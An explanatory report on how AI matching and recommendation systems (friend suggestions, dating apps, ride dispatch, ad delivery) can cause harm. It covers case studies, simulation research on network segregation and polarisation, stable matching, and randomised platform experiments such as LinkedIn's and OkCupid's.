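# Harms from AI systems that match and route people

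## How matching systems work and how a connection can do harm

A matching system is software that chooses which people to connect with each other, or with which jobs, goods and services. Social networks use matching systems to suggest friends, dating apps to suggest partners, ride-hailing companies to pair drivers with passengers, and advertising platforms to decide who sees which advertisement. Many learn from records of past behaviour which pairings people tend to accept. Most pairings are harmless or useful, but a pairing can do damage even when neither side, taken alone, breaks any rule.

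In the summer of 2015, a psychiatrist in a small town noticed that Facebook had started suggesting her patients to her as friends. Splinter's *Facebook recommended that this psychiatrist's patients friend each other* (2016) gives her account. One patient, a snowboarder in his thirties, showed her his own suggestions, which were full of older and infirm strangers, including a 70-year-old man with a walker. He guessed that they were her patients too, and she recognised some of them. Another patient learned the full name of someone she had seen in the office elevator when Facebook suggested that person as a friend. The psychiatrist's patients included people with HIV, people who had attempted suicide and women in violent relationships. The suggestions were enough to expose patients to one another, though nobody in the story had posted anything unlawful or sent an abusive message.

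Nobody outside Facebook knows why it happened. The reporter guessed that the patients had the psychiatrist's number in their phones, and that the software treated a shared contact as a sign that they knew each other. Facebook said it lacked the information to explain the suggestions. In *Giving Your Phone Number to Facebook Can Be a Bad Idea*, Roberts (2016) found it hard to point to any other explanation, but that isn't proof. The case also relies on one doctor's account, since health privacy rules kept the reporter from talking to the patients.

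### From millions of accounts to a short list

Facebook's friend suggestions come from a people recommender, a matching system that suggests accounts to follow, befriend or message. Instagram has one too, and Meta explains how it works in *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system*, a public description updated in March 2025.

No system can score every possible pair, so the software first gathers a manageable pool of candidates for each user, a step called candidate generation. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) reports 194 million users in the friendship graph of the Russian social network VK, which makes about 19 quadrillion pairs. Instagram draws its candidates from followers of accounts the user already follows, accounts popular in the user's region, and accounts related to topics the user has recently engaged with. LinkedIn's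 *360Brew* (2025) describes the same two-stage approach for jobs, posts and people. The first stage uses little compute and should miss few good candidates, and the second uses more compute to rank those that remain.

One of VK's tools for this stage is the Adamic–Adar score, an old formula that adds up 1/log(number of friends) over every friend two users share. A shared friend with 50 friends adds about 0.26, while one with 10,000 adds about 0.11. Popular friends count for less because knowing the same obscure person is stronger evidence of a connection than knowing the same celebrity. If Facebook used phone contacts in anything like this way, a psychiatrist whose number is in a few dozen phones would count as strong evidence that her patients are connected.

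Instagram's system next scores each suggested account by predicting, among other things, how likely the user is to follow it, how likely it is to follow back, and how likely the user is to visit its profile afterwards. These predictions draw on mutual friends and on how long the suggested account has already been following the user. Meta lists the length of time under four of the five predictions it describes, but does not say whether a longer time raises or lowers an account's score. If it raises the score, a stranger can improve his chances of being suggested to someone by following them and waiting.

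VK's friend-recommendation model learns from suggestions that users saw, each labelled y = 1 if the user added the friend and y = 0 if they ignored or hid the suggestion. For each pair of users, the model predicts the probability f that one will add the other. Training minimises the average of −[y log f + (1 − y) log(1 − f)], which is smallest when the predicted probabilities match how often people accept. The model keeps two summaries of every user, one as a recipient of suggestions and one as a candidate, and its inputs include age and gender. The formula leaves out what happens after someone adds a friend, so an addition that ended in harassment still counts as a success. In a live test, the system raised friend additions from recommendations by 16 percent.

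The next step is filtering. Instagram removes blocked and deactivated accounts and applies what Meta calls integrity processes to material that may break its guidelines. It also declines to recommend certain accounts, such as those that have bought likes or have ties to violent movements. These rules apply to one account at a time. The psychiatrist's patients faced pair risk, the chance that an introduction (one connection that a matching system proposes or makes) leads to harm. Pair risk depends on both sides and on the setting, and Meta's description does not mention predicting it. But the description is partial, and Instagram's internal figures show that staff counted risky suggestions at some point.

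The remaining step is allocation, which means deciding who gets the available places. This is fairly easy on Instagram because the same account can appear in any number of lists. Allocation becomes the central problem when whatever is being offered is scarce.

### Dates, rides, advertisements and agents

On many dating apps, both people have to say yes before either can write, so the system has to predict both people's interest. Suppose A would accept B with probability 0.6, but B would accept A with probability 0.05. If the two choices are independent, the pair matches 3 times in 100. A pair at 0.3 each way matches 9 times in 100, so a system built to produce matches should prefer it. Instagram uses a milder version of this calculation when it predicts both a follow and a follow-back. Requiring mutual consent prevents much unwanted contact, but it offers little protection against a person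 who lies, because the other person consents based on the profile.

Dispatch, the assignment of drivers or workers to requests, takes most of the choice away from both sides. Uber at first immediately gave each rider the closest free driver. It now considers nearby riders and drivers in one batch and pairs them to reduce the average wait. Suppose Ann is 1 minute from the first driver and 3 from the second, while Ben is 2 minutes from the first and 9 from the second. If Ann is served first, she gets the first driver and Ben waits 9 minutes for the second, for a total wait of 10 minutes. Pairing them together gives Ben the first driver and Ann the second, which reduces the total to 5 minutes. Ann waits 2 minutes longer, and which driver she gets now depends on Ben's location. Uber also lists traffic and city layout as factors, and it has built a score for the risk in a proposed pairing.

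Advertising is a form of routing, where a system sends a person, request, advertisement or offer to one recipient among many. The advertiser picks a target group, and the platform then chooses who within that group sees the advertisement, a step called ad delivery. Meta tells developers that its system bids for each showing on the advertiser's behalf, bidding high when the showing is likely to serve the advertiser's goal and low when it is not. The advertisement therefore tends to go to people who respond and are cheap to reach.

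A children's jewellery maker aimed her Instagram advertisements at interests that Meta associates mostly with women, but they went almost entirely to adult men. Keller and Valentino-DeVries (2024), in *On Instagram, a Jewelry Ad Draws Solicitations for Sex With a 5-Year-Old*, ran test advertisements with the same photographs. Pictures of the clothing and necklace alone went to men 64 percent of the time, and pictures that included the five-year-old model went to men 95 percent of the time. Four convicted sex offenders messaged the accounts, liked the photographs or commented. Meta called the test a "manufactured experience" and blamed the low quality of the advertisements, which came from new accounts and had no text. That might explain the 64 percent, but the researcher Piotr Sapiezynski pointed out to the reporters that it does not explain the gap between the two sets of pictures.

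This result does not hold for all pictures of children, though. In *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) found that ads showing children went more to older women, while ads showing younger women went disproportionately to men aged 55 and over. Delivery evidently depends on the particular picture and on who has responded to similar ones.

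An agentic broker is an AI agent that finds, contacts or negotiates with counterparties for someone. The same software may both choose whom to approach and write the message.

### Three levels of harm

Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2025) summarise an existing classification of algorithmic harms in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*. It has five categories: interpersonal harms, harms of allocation, poor quality of service, harms to society, and harms of representation, such as stereotyping. Harms of representation mostly concern content. The other four fit fairly naturally into harm to a matched pair, harm to people the system leaves out or serves worse, and harm to the network or to third parties.

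A connection can harm only one of the two people it links. The anthropologist Dragana Kaurin, who fled Sarajevo as a child, told Coda Story that Facebook had suggested she connect with her first-grade teacher. She remembered the teacher separating the class by ethnicity shortly before the war, and it was widely rumoured that the teacher had later shot at civilians. Kaurin could not function for the rest of the day. Another former pupil might have welcomed the same suggestion or not cared, and Facebook could not have predicted these different reactions from the teacher's account alone.

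People can also lose out because an introduction never happens. *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2018) describes a field test of an advertisement for careers in science and technology that was meant to reach both men and women. Fewer women than men saw it. Advertisers pay more to reach young women, so a system that buys the cheapest views shows the advertisement to more men than women. The women who missed it couldn't complain because they had no way of knowing it existed.

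Network harm is visible only across many introductions. Suppose a city has two communities, and people would form 30 percent of their new friendships across the divide without a recommender. A recommender that relies on shared friends makes only 10 percent of its introductions across it. If half of all new friendships come through the recommender, the share that crosses the divide falls to 20 percent, even though each new friendship may be good. These figures are invented, but the mechanism depends only on the recommender favoring friends of friends. A match can also affect third parties, for instance when an infection passes from a matched couple to a later partner who never used the app.

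### How much harm the system adds

Some of the people a system brings together would have come to harm anyway. A fair count needs the counterfactual connection, meaning whatever contact the same people would have had without the system: a date through friends, a taxi from the rank, or nobody. Then

**attributable harm = introductions × (chance of harm with the system − chance of harm under the counterfactual connection)**

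Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dating app makes 1,000,000 introductions a year and that 5 in 10,000 lead to serious harm, for a total of 500 cases. Without the app, the same people would have met others in bars and through friends, or met no one, at an average risk of 3 in 10,000. The harm attributable to the app is therefore 1,000,000 × (0.0005 − 0.0003) = 200 cases. A critic who cites all 500 overstates the harm the app adds, but the company can't dismiss the additional 200 by saying that people have always met bad dates.

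The second probability is harder to estimate because nobody observes it directly. The total will be negative for a system that replaces something more dangerous. A single calculation for all users may mislead, because an average can hide a transfer of risk, for example from adults to teenagers. The formula also leaves out people who get no introduction, such as the women who never saw the job advertisement. It is unusually easy to apply to the psychiatrist's patients, because without the suggestions most of them would at most have nodded to each other in the elevator and wouldn't have known each other's names.

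### Where content ends and connection begins

Moderation, whether by people or software, usually checks whether a single post, message or account breaks a rule. The jewellery photograph doesn't break one, so it is rightly allowed. Former Meta employees told Keller and Valentino-DeVries that safety teams looked for harmful advertisements, such as those for scams or illegal drugs, and that benign ones delivered to dangerous audiences were harder to spot. Checking a model's outputs one by one also misses harmful connections, because a suggested name has nothing wrong with it by itself.

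A scam is bad content whoever sees it, but routing can also concentrate it on people who have already responded to scams. In November 2025, Reuters described internal Meta documents it had obtained, in an article reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because the system personalises by interest. Meta's content rules also failed to cover many scams. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples, staff found that only 23 percent broke its policies; the rest broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Meta said that the documents gave a selective view and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months.

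The same reporting describes a fraud in which matching played no evident part. Someone hijacked a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme, and a former colleague who had known the recruiter for years lost C$40,000. The false identity and persuasive messages caused the harm, so changing the friend suggestions would not have prevented it.

The sharpest dispute over the boundary concerns Omegle, a site that paired strangers at random for private chats. In 2014 it paired A.M., an eleven-year-old girl, with a man in his late thirties who then coerced her for three years into making sexual images. She later sued, and Omegle invoked Section 230, the US law that bars courts from treating online services as the publishers of what their users post. In 2022 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead, reasoning that she faulted Omegle for connecting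 children with adult men, which happened before any content was exchanged. Goldman, in *Omegle Denied Section 230 Dismissal*, calls this obviously wrong. He argues that if Omegle had matched the two but never let them communicate, the girl would not have been harmed, so the harm must come from the content.

This abuse required both the match and the messages, so Goldman is right that it needed messages, but that doesn't show that the match played no part. His point also doesn't hold for every introduction, since the psychiatrist's patients lost their privacy before anyone sent a message. He could fairly reply that a name on a profile is content too, which shows how hard it can be to separate content from the introduction itself. In practice, it helps to vary one at a time. The choice of recipient matters if the same message or profile would have been harmless to someone else, and the content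 matters if a different message to the same person would have been harmless. Both matter in A.M.'s case. The parties settled, so no trial tested the judge's reasoning. A.M.'s lawyer told Lawfare that Omegle's closure was a condition of the settlement.

### What people get from being matched

These systems have real benefits, though they are less well documented than their heavy use might suggest. *Prefer2SD* (2025) argues that friend suggestions in online role-playing games foster lasting social ties when they fit a player's preferences. VK's extra 16 percent is a measured gain, but in accepted suggestions, and an unknown share of the added connections will be between people who never speak. Job recommendations can show an opening to someone who has no contacts in the trade.

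People who have few others like them nearby probably gain the most from being matched. Instagram doesn't recommend accounts that mention suicide or self-harm in their name or profile, except those devoted to support, awareness and recovery, so it can still suggest these to someone whose town has no support group. For a person with a rare illness, an unprompted introduction to a fellow patient may be the most useful thing a social network does. The same kind of introduction exposed the psychiatrist's patients. Safety rules can also block helpful connections along with harmful ones. Goldman objects that separating all adults from all minors on Omegle would have required checking everyone's age, which would have reduced privacy, and would have cut off many conversations that do young people good.

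## Models of how recommendations reshape networks

The divided city in the previous section was a very small model. Researchers build larger ones on a computer by creating an artificial network, applying a recommender to it repeatedly, and measuring what changes. They can also rerun the same network without the recommender, which nobody can do with Facebook.

### Three preferences and a feedback loop

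Most of these models combine three tendencies. The first is triangle closing. If Ann knows Ben and Ben knows Cat, suggesting Cat to Ann would complete a triangle of friends. VK's Adamic–Adar score is one way to rank such suggestions. The second is a preference for similar people, which network researchers call homophily. A group is homophilic if its members link to each other more than its size would predict, and heterophilic if they do so less. The third is a preference for people who are already popular.

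When a suggestion succeeds, the new link feeds back into later suggestions because it becomes part of the network that the software reads in the next round. It also affects friendships that the software never proposed. Suppose a recommender links Ann to Ben, and a newcomer, Fay, then befriends Ann and meets Ben through her. Fay and Ben's friendship depends on the earlier suggestion, even though it looks spontaneous. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tracked such links in a simulation and found that newcomers kept forming them at a steady rate after the recommender stopped.

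The effect of favoring popular people can be calculated by hand. In an example network of 100 people, 20 belong to a minority. Each minority member starts with 5 followers and each majority member with 10, so the minority has 100 of the 900 follower links, or 11.1 percent. In each round, the system suggests one account to each person, with a probability proportional to the account's current number of followers, and everyone accepts.

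In the first round, the minority can expect 100 × 100/900 = 11.1 of the 100 new links. It then has 111.1 of the 1,000 links, so it can expect another 100 × 111.1/1,000 = 11.1 in the second round. After two rounds, the average minority member has 6.1 followers and the average majority member has 12.2. The gap between them has grown from 5 to 6.1, but the minority's share of all followers is still one-ninth.

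Proportional suggestions therefore keep a disadvantage the same on average, while a steeper rule deepens it. If the chance of being suggested depends on the square of an account's follower count, a majority member is initially four times as likely to be suggested as a minority member, and the minority's share begins to fall.

| Rule for choosing accounts | Minority's new followers, round 1 | Round 2 | Minority's share of all followers afterwards |
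|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for everyone | 20 | 20 | 12.7% |
| In proportion to followers | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1% |
| In proportion to followers squared | 5.9 | 5.3 | 10.1% |

A list that shows everyone the same few most popular accounts favours popular accounts even more strongly. Giving accounts equal chances is also harder than the first row suggests. *Random Isn't Always Fair* (2022) shows that exposure can be unequal across a system even when every ranking treats its candidates equally, because some candidates appear in more of the pools being ranked. An account with many followers is a friend of a friend to many people, so drawing names at random from each person's friends of friends still favours it.

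### When a minority gains or loses visibility

In the example above, the minority's outcome depended only on the followers it started with. *Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) also varied whom each group preferred to follow. The researchers generated networks of 1,000 accounts, 30 percent of them in a minority. Each group had a setting from 0 to 1 for how strongly it favoured its own members, with 0.5 as neutral, and the researchers tested all 121 combinations of the two settings in steps of 0.1. In each of 30 rounds, every account followed the algorithm's top suggestion and dropped one existing link at random, which kept the number of links constant.

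The measure of visibility was the minority's share of the top 10 percent of accounts by PageRank, a score that gives more weight to followers who have high scores. None of the five algorithms used group membership.

| Algorithm | Whom it suggests | Effect on the minority's visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised PageRank | Accounts reached most often by random walks that keep restarting from the user | Mostly none, but losses outnumber gains |
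| Who-to-follow, from Twitter | Accounts followed by a small circle close to the user | Mostly none, but losses outnumber gains |
| Two-hops | Accounts followed by many of the people the user follows | Mostly none, but losses outnumber gains |
| Common-followed | Accounts that follow the same people as the user | Large gains and large losses |
| Node2vec | Accounts with a similar learned summary of their place in the network | Smaller changes, fairly balanced |

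The first three algorithms hurt the minority most clearly when both groups preferred to follow members of the other group. The likely reason is that friends of friends then come mostly from the user's own group, and 70 percent of users belong to the majority. A majority member, for example, follows minority accounts, which follow majority accounts. But the minority usually started out over-represented at the top of these networks, so part of its loss brought it closer to its share of the population.

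When both groups strongly favoured their own members, at 0.8 each, the same three algorithms strengthened links to the majority, and the minority again lost visibility. When the starting network had the majority at 0.7 and the minority at 0.9, the algorithms could instead strengthen links within the minority and raise its visibility. When one group favoured its own members and the other favoured outsiders, the algorithms left the initial imbalance roughly unchanged.

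Common-followed disadvantaged the minority most when minority members favoured their own group more strongly than majority members did. When both groups favoured their own members, common-followed and node2vec increased the share of links within each group, so a minority could become more visible while the network became more segregated. All five algorithms closed triangles, linking accounts that already had a connection in common, and all except node2vec made follower counts more unequal.

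These networks were entirely synthetic, and Ferrara and colleagues say they have not validated the results on real data. In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) started with data from 500,000 users of the Spanish social network Tuenti. They split the users into two groups at age 16, then changed group labels and redirected links to create networks with different minorities. In each of 20 rounds, a fifth of the users received three suggestions and accepted about one. The researchers measured exposure, the share of all suggestions that pointed to a minority member.

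A homophilic minority gained exposure under every recommender tested, and a heterophilic one lost a little. Adamic–Adar had a weak effect, while a method based on random walks and another that learns from patterns in existing links had much stronger effects. How users chose among the three suggestions made little difference.

The gains went to very few people, so a group can do well on average while most of its members become harder to find. In a network with a homophilic minority of 10 percent, the most followed 1 percent of that minority received more than 75 percent of the group's exposure after only five rounds. Even with Adamic–Adar, about 20 percent of users got 75 percent of the exposure.

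The two studies partly disagree about networks where both groups favour their own members. Fabbri and colleagues found that the minority still gained exposure, while Ferrara found that it could lose visibility. The studies used different networks and different measures, and a group can be suggested more often yet still have few members among the most visible people. Neither measure captures harm, because being suggested more often helps a job seeker or a musician but may bring a 15-year-old more contact from strangers.

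In a doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) reprints the 2022 experiments and draws the stronger conclusion that reordering a list of suggestions is not enough and that designers should deliberately connect separated parts of the network. The thesis adds no new experiment on link recommendation. Its nearest test concerns road directions, where the shortest route sends all the passing trade to the same businesses. Varying the route, with every step still bringing the traveller closer to the destination, spread visits more evenly and kept journey lengths competitive.

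It isn't clear that this carries over to people, who can decline a suggested friend. Connecting separated parts of a network means introducing strangers, so reducing segregation this way could raise pair risk. The thesis also describes node2vec as able to mitigate polarisation, which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 finding that it increased links within groups when both groups were homophilic.

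### Shared friends and opposing opinions

Segregation matters more if it changes what people think. In *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) modelled how opinions and friendships change together. They found that when an algorithm recommends people with many friends in common, users end up in echo chambers because their friends know each other, and opinions can polarise even if nobody is trying to avoid disagreement.

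Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, include the 2021 rewiring rule as a special case. Apart from a little random noise, it is

**chance of a suggestion ∝ (number of shared friends)^η**

The exponent η sets how much shared friends matter. Compare a candidate who has ten friends in common with the user and one who has two. With η = 1 the first is 5 times as likely to be suggested, and with η = 3 the first is 125 times as likely. Each user accepts one suggestion per round and drops an old friend at random. Everyone's opinion x, which is positive on one side of an issue and negative on the other, then changes to

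**new x = 0.99x + 0.1 × average of tanh(0.3 × each friend's opinion)**

The first term makes people slowly lose interest in the topic. The second pulls them towards their friends' opinions, and the tanh function limits how much influence an extreme friend can have. With these settings, a connected network whose friendships are fixed or change at random always reaches agreement, so any lasting split must come from the recommender. The model isolates the recommender's effect well, but only because it leaves out everything else that divides people.

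Dantas Franco and colleagues compared suggestions based on shared friends with suggestions based on shared opinions, averaging 50 simulations for each setting. Strong reliance on shared opinions split the network into two opposing camps of about equal size with no links between them. Strong reliance on shared friends produced one close-knit majority and many small dissenting groups. The network split at a lower level of reliance on shared opinions than on shared friends. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) uses a different model of opinion and also finds that friend-of-a-friend links break a network into many small pieces.

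Surprisingly, when Dantas Franco and colleagues combined strong matching by opinion with a weak preference for shared friends (triangle closing, with η below 1), the network stayed connected and opinions were less extreme. This happened only when opinion had somewhat more weight than shared friends. When opinion had even more weight, the camps drew apart, and when it had less, one side took over.

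Santos and colleagues also considered people whose opinions move further away from those of their opponents after contact. When the population also included people whose opinions move closer, linking users with few shared friends moderated opinions. So contact across a divide can help overall even when it pushes some people's opinions further away.

A recommender's effect also depends on what is spreading through the network. Komander et al. (2025), in *Modeling Link Recommendations as a Network Growth Mechanism*, distinguish simple contagion, which can pass through a single contact as an infection does, from complex contagion, which needs reinforcement from several contacts. Most recommenders changed simple contagion only modestly. Complex contagion spread well when recommendations based on similarity or tight clusters were moderately strong, but fell sharply when they were very strong.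 A change that slows a harmful fad could therefore do little to slow a disease.

### The answer depends on the comparison

Ferrara's two-hops algorithm made networks more clustered, but friend-of-friend suggestions in Zhang and colleagues' simulation made them less clustered. Much of the difference probably comes from how each recommender chooses among friends of friends. Zhang's picks one at random, while Ferrara's picks the one with the most connecting paths, which closes more triangles at once.

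A recommender's effect on inequality can also change over time. In Zhang and colleagues' model, newcomers join throughout. While the recommender was running, friend-of-friend suggestions made the number of links per person more equal. After it stopped, inequality rose well above what it would have been without a recommender, because earlier users had collected many links and newcomers had few. This delayed effect was smaller when every new link replaced an old one. Ferrara's model always replaces links, so it would probably miss most of this effect.

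The choice of baseline can reverse a result. The proper baseline is the same network growing without suggestions. A before-and-after comparison made the effect of friend-of-friend suggestions on clustering look about twice as large as it was. For suggestions based on similarity, it showed a fall in clustering when the recommender had caused a rise. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Abebe and others in which triangle closing reduces segregation compared with the starting network but increases it compared with adding links at random.

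Simulations can show that shared-friend suggestions alone can divide a network under stated assumptions, but not how large the effect is on Instagram, where people ignore most suggestions for reasons no model includes and the software weighs many signals. In an article for the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Advanced Study, the researchers who built the 2021 model say current applications probably rely on shared friends, which is reasonable but still an assumption. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders and polarisation, finds the most direct evidence for effects on what people see and weaker evidence for effects on their attitudes.

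### Stable matches can still be dangerous

In the models so far, an account can gain any number of followers. Jobs, school places and partners are scarce, and economists study how to allocate them as matching markets. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the classic method, deferred acceptance, in 1962. For two groups of people seeking partners, it works like this:

1. Everyone ranks the people in the other group whom they would accept.
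2. Each person in one group proposes to their first choice.
3. Each person who receives proposals provisionally keeps the best acceptable one and rejects the rest.
4. Everyone who has been rejected proposes to the next person on their list.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no rejected person has anyone left to ask. The provisional matches then become final.

The process must end, because nobody proposes to the same person twice. The result is stable, meaning that nobody has a partner they consider unacceptable and no two people both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Suppose Leo prefers Clara to his partner. He must have asked Clara earlier, and she must have turned him down for someone she liked better. She only changes partners for someone she prefers, so she still likes her partner more than Leo. It also matters who proposes, because proposers get the best partner they could have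 in any stable match, while the other side gets the worst.

Stability depends on the rankings people submit. Suppose Karl and Leo both prefer Clara to Dora, and both women prefer Karl to Leo. Both men ask Clara, who keeps Karl, and Leo then asks Dora, who accepts. The match is stable under these rankings even if Karl has a history of violence that his profile omits and Clara ranked him based on that profile.

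Now suppose a friend warns Clara about Karl, so she removes him from her list and keeps Leo instead. Karl then asks Dora, who accepts because she prefers him and hasn't heard the warning. The new match is as stable as the old one, but now Dora is in danger instead of Clara. Warning one user protects that user, but the risk to the whole group falls only if the system also changes whom it offers to everyone else.

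Third parties, such as a later partner who catches an infection, have even less protection, because nobody asks them for a ranking. Two people looking for an accomplice in a fraud may rank each other first, and their victims cannot break up the match.

### Crowding around popular people

Deferred acceptance prevents offers from piling up on a few popular people, because each person keeps only one offer at a time. A dating app that lets everyone message the most attractive users has no such limit. Suppose an app shows 100 users the same ten popular profiles out of 100, and each user sends one message. Each popular person gets ten messages on average. If they can manage two conversations each, at most 20 of the 100 senders get a reply, and the other 90 profiles receive no messages. If the app instead directs each message to a different profile and half the recipients decline, there are 50 conversations.

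Predicting mutual interest only partly reduces crowding, because it is done for each pair separately. A popular person with a 30 percent chance of accepting any one of 100 admirers would still get about 30 matches. Crowding wastes most of the admirers' effort and leaves the popular person less time to check each stranger, which could affect their safety.

Neglected people may also leave, which can drive others away. *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies this on platforms that match audiences with creators, such as musicians. In the model, users leave if the suggested creators don't suit them, and creators leave if their audience is too small. Suppose two creators each need four viewers. Seven users prefer the first, and three will accept only the second. Giving everyone their favourite leaves the second creator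 with three viewers, so that creator quits and those three users leave too. If one of the seven also likes the second creator well enough to stay, sending that user there keeps all ten users and both creators.

Huttenlocher and colleagues prove that always matching users with their favourite creators can, in the worst case, lose almost all the long-term engagement that a system optimised for it would keep. Finding the best arrangement, or even guaranteeing one within a fixed fraction of the best, is computationally intractable in general. In their simulations, a simpler rule often did well. It starts with the creators who have the smallest potential audiences and sends them as many suitable users as possible. On a dating app, the equivalent would be to show some users a second choice so that overlooked people receive messages too.

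## Randomised experiments on live platforms

Researchers can simulate the same network with and without a recommender, but only with artificial people. A company can make a similar comparison with real users by randomly assigning them to different versions of its matching system. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so any later difference between them should come from the software. That reasoning fails if what happens to one group also affects the other, which is common when people compete for the same partners, drivers or jobs.

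### Weaker ties and new jobs on LinkedIn

LinkedIn ran randomised experiments on People You May Know, the tool that suggests new contacts to its members. The first round, in 2015, covered more than 4 million people, and the second, in 2019, covered more than 16 million. During the second round, members made about 2 billion new connections and sent more than 70 million job applications. Those applications led to 600,000 new jobs, a count that includes all jobs members got through them, whether or not the suggestions caused them.

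LinkedIn's software predicts how likely a member is to send an invitation, how likely the other person is to accept, and how much the two will interact afterwards. To improve the tool, LinkedIn varied these predictions and the weight given to each, so some members saw more people with whom they shared many contacts, and others saw more people with whom they shared few. According to a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald, researchers at LinkedIn and MIT thought of using the tests to study job-finding only after the first round. An old theory in sociology holds that acquaintances are more useful than close friends for finding work, because close friends tend to hear about the same openings.

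The team, which included LinkedIn's Karthik Rajkumar and MIT's Sinan Aral, published its results in the journal Science in 2022. It measured how strongly two members, A and B, were tied by the overlap between their contacts:

**strength = shared contacts ÷ (A's contacts + B's contacts − shared contacts − 2)**

If two members each have 100 contacts and share 10, the strength of their connection is 10/188, or 0.05. If they share 50, it is 50/148, or 0.34. The researchers also counted the messages that each pair exchanged after connecting. They credited a connection with a job if one member joined a company where the other had started at least a year earlier, and the two had already been connected for at least a year.

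Using only the differences that random assignment had produced, the researchers found that the chance of a job rose with the number of shared contacts up to about ten and then fell. When they measured the strength of ties by messages, the weakest ties helped most. Strong ties seemed to lead to more jobs when the researchers ignored the random assignment and compared connections directly, but that comparison is misleading because people in the same trade and town share many contacts and may end up at the same employers anyway.

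Members who received more suggestions of moderately weak contacts were twice as likely to get jobs at those contacts' companies as members who received more suggestions of strong ones. Their chance of finding any job did not necessarily double, and the chance that a particular new connection led to a job was well under 1 percent. A comparison of members instead of individual connections had too little statistical power to confirm which strength of connection worked best.

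The best suggestions also depended on the industry. Weak ties produced more applications to industries that rely heavily on software, and strong ties produced more to industries that rely on it less. Using the same setting for everyone would therefore help some workers and disadvantage others.

The experiments show that a name in a list of suggestions can change where someone works a year or more later. A suggestion could also connect someone with a fraudster or a stalker, but the experiments counted only jobs and applications, so they don't measure how often this happens. Even a software change that raised the chance of serious harm by only one in a million per connection would cause 2,000 more cases across 2 billion connections.

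### False compatibility scores on OkCupid

The dating site OkCupid tested the effects of misleading users about how well they matched. The site calculates a match percentage for each pair from their answers to a series of questions. Rudder (2014), one of the site's founders, disclosed in the blog post *We Experiment On Human Beings!* that OkCupid had told pairs with a true score of 30 percent that they were a 90 percent match. It later told good matches that they were bad ones. The Society Pages (2014) describes the fuller design, in which pairs with true scores of 30, 60 and 90 percent saw a random score that was wrong two-thirds of the time.

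OkCupid counted an exchange of four messages as a conversation. The figure for poor matches who saw their true score comes from the results chart in Rudder's post, and the other two figures come from Refinery29 (2014).

| True match | Match shown | Chance that a first message became a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | about 10% |
| 30% | 90% | 17% |
| 90% | 30% | 16% |

The false score made poor matches more likely to write to each other and about 70 percent more likely to have a conversation. Rudder concluded that believing they were compatible worked as well as being compatible, although good matches who also saw a high score did best.

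One user objected in the comments that four messages don't show that two people like each other. She had been on dates with matches above 90 percent who bored her, and had kept talking because their high scores made her expect better. Her objection is a good one, but it makes the result more worrying for safety, since a high score may also lead people to give a stranger more time and trust. OkCupid saw a similar but noisier pattern in how often pairs exchanged contact details. It did not report whether any of the resulting dates went badly.

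### How a test can move harm from one group to another

Suppose a city has 200,000 ride-hailing trips a month. Half the drivers have 1 incident per 1,000 trips, the other half have 3, and each half makes 100,000 trips, so the city can expect 100 + 300 = 400 incidents a month. The company tests a new dispatch method that sends the safer drivers to half of its riders and the remaining drivers to the other half.

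| | Incidents among treated riders | Incidents among controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| During the test | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| New dispatch for everyone | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The new dispatch moves 100 incidents from the treated riders to the controls by sending the treated riders the safer drivers. The total number of incidents stays the same, but the test looks successful because the treated riders have two-thirds fewer than the controls. Extending the new dispatch to everyone would not reduce incidents, because the safer drivers can still make only half the trips. This is called interference, which occurs when treating some users changes the outcomes of others.

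Better matching can reduce total incidents if risk depends on the pairing of driver and passenger, not just on the driver. Suppose the riskier drivers' average of 3 incidents per 1,000 trips combines a rate of 5 with lone passengers and 1 with groups, and that half of all trips are of each type. Assigning safer drivers to all lone passengers and riskier drivers to all groups would produce 100 incidents for each type of trip. The city's total would fall from 400 to 200, and this improvement would last if the company adopted the rule everywhere.

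LinkedIn's researchers made three checks for interference. They found that members' posts and messages hardly changed and that the number of invitations people received did not depend on their group, and they judged LinkedIn large enough that one member's new connections would not use up another's suggestions. None of these checks covers competition for jobs. If a suggestion helps Ann get a job that would otherwise have gone to Ben in another group, members as a whole have gained nothing, yet the comparison between groups shows a benefit.

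### Randomising whole markets

One solution is to randomise whole clusters of people who compete with each other. The ride-hailing company could introduce the new dispatch in some cities and keep the old one in others. Since dispatch in one city can't draw safe drivers from another, the test would correctly show no effect in the first example and a real one in the second.

*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias on Airbnb. For six days in March 2019, the company raised or lowered the guest fees on 2.6 million listings. The researchers grouped listings that tended to appear in the same guests' searches into clusters of up to 1,000. They assigned higher or lower fees to each listing individually in a quarter of the clusters, and to whole clusters in the rest.

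Higher fees appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing when listings were assigned individually, but by only 0.277 when whole clusters were assigned together. Interference therefore accounted for about 20 percent of the first estimate, give or take 9 percentage points. Guests who saw more expensive and cheaper homes side by side probably chose the cheaper ones, so some bookings moved to other listings instead of being lost.

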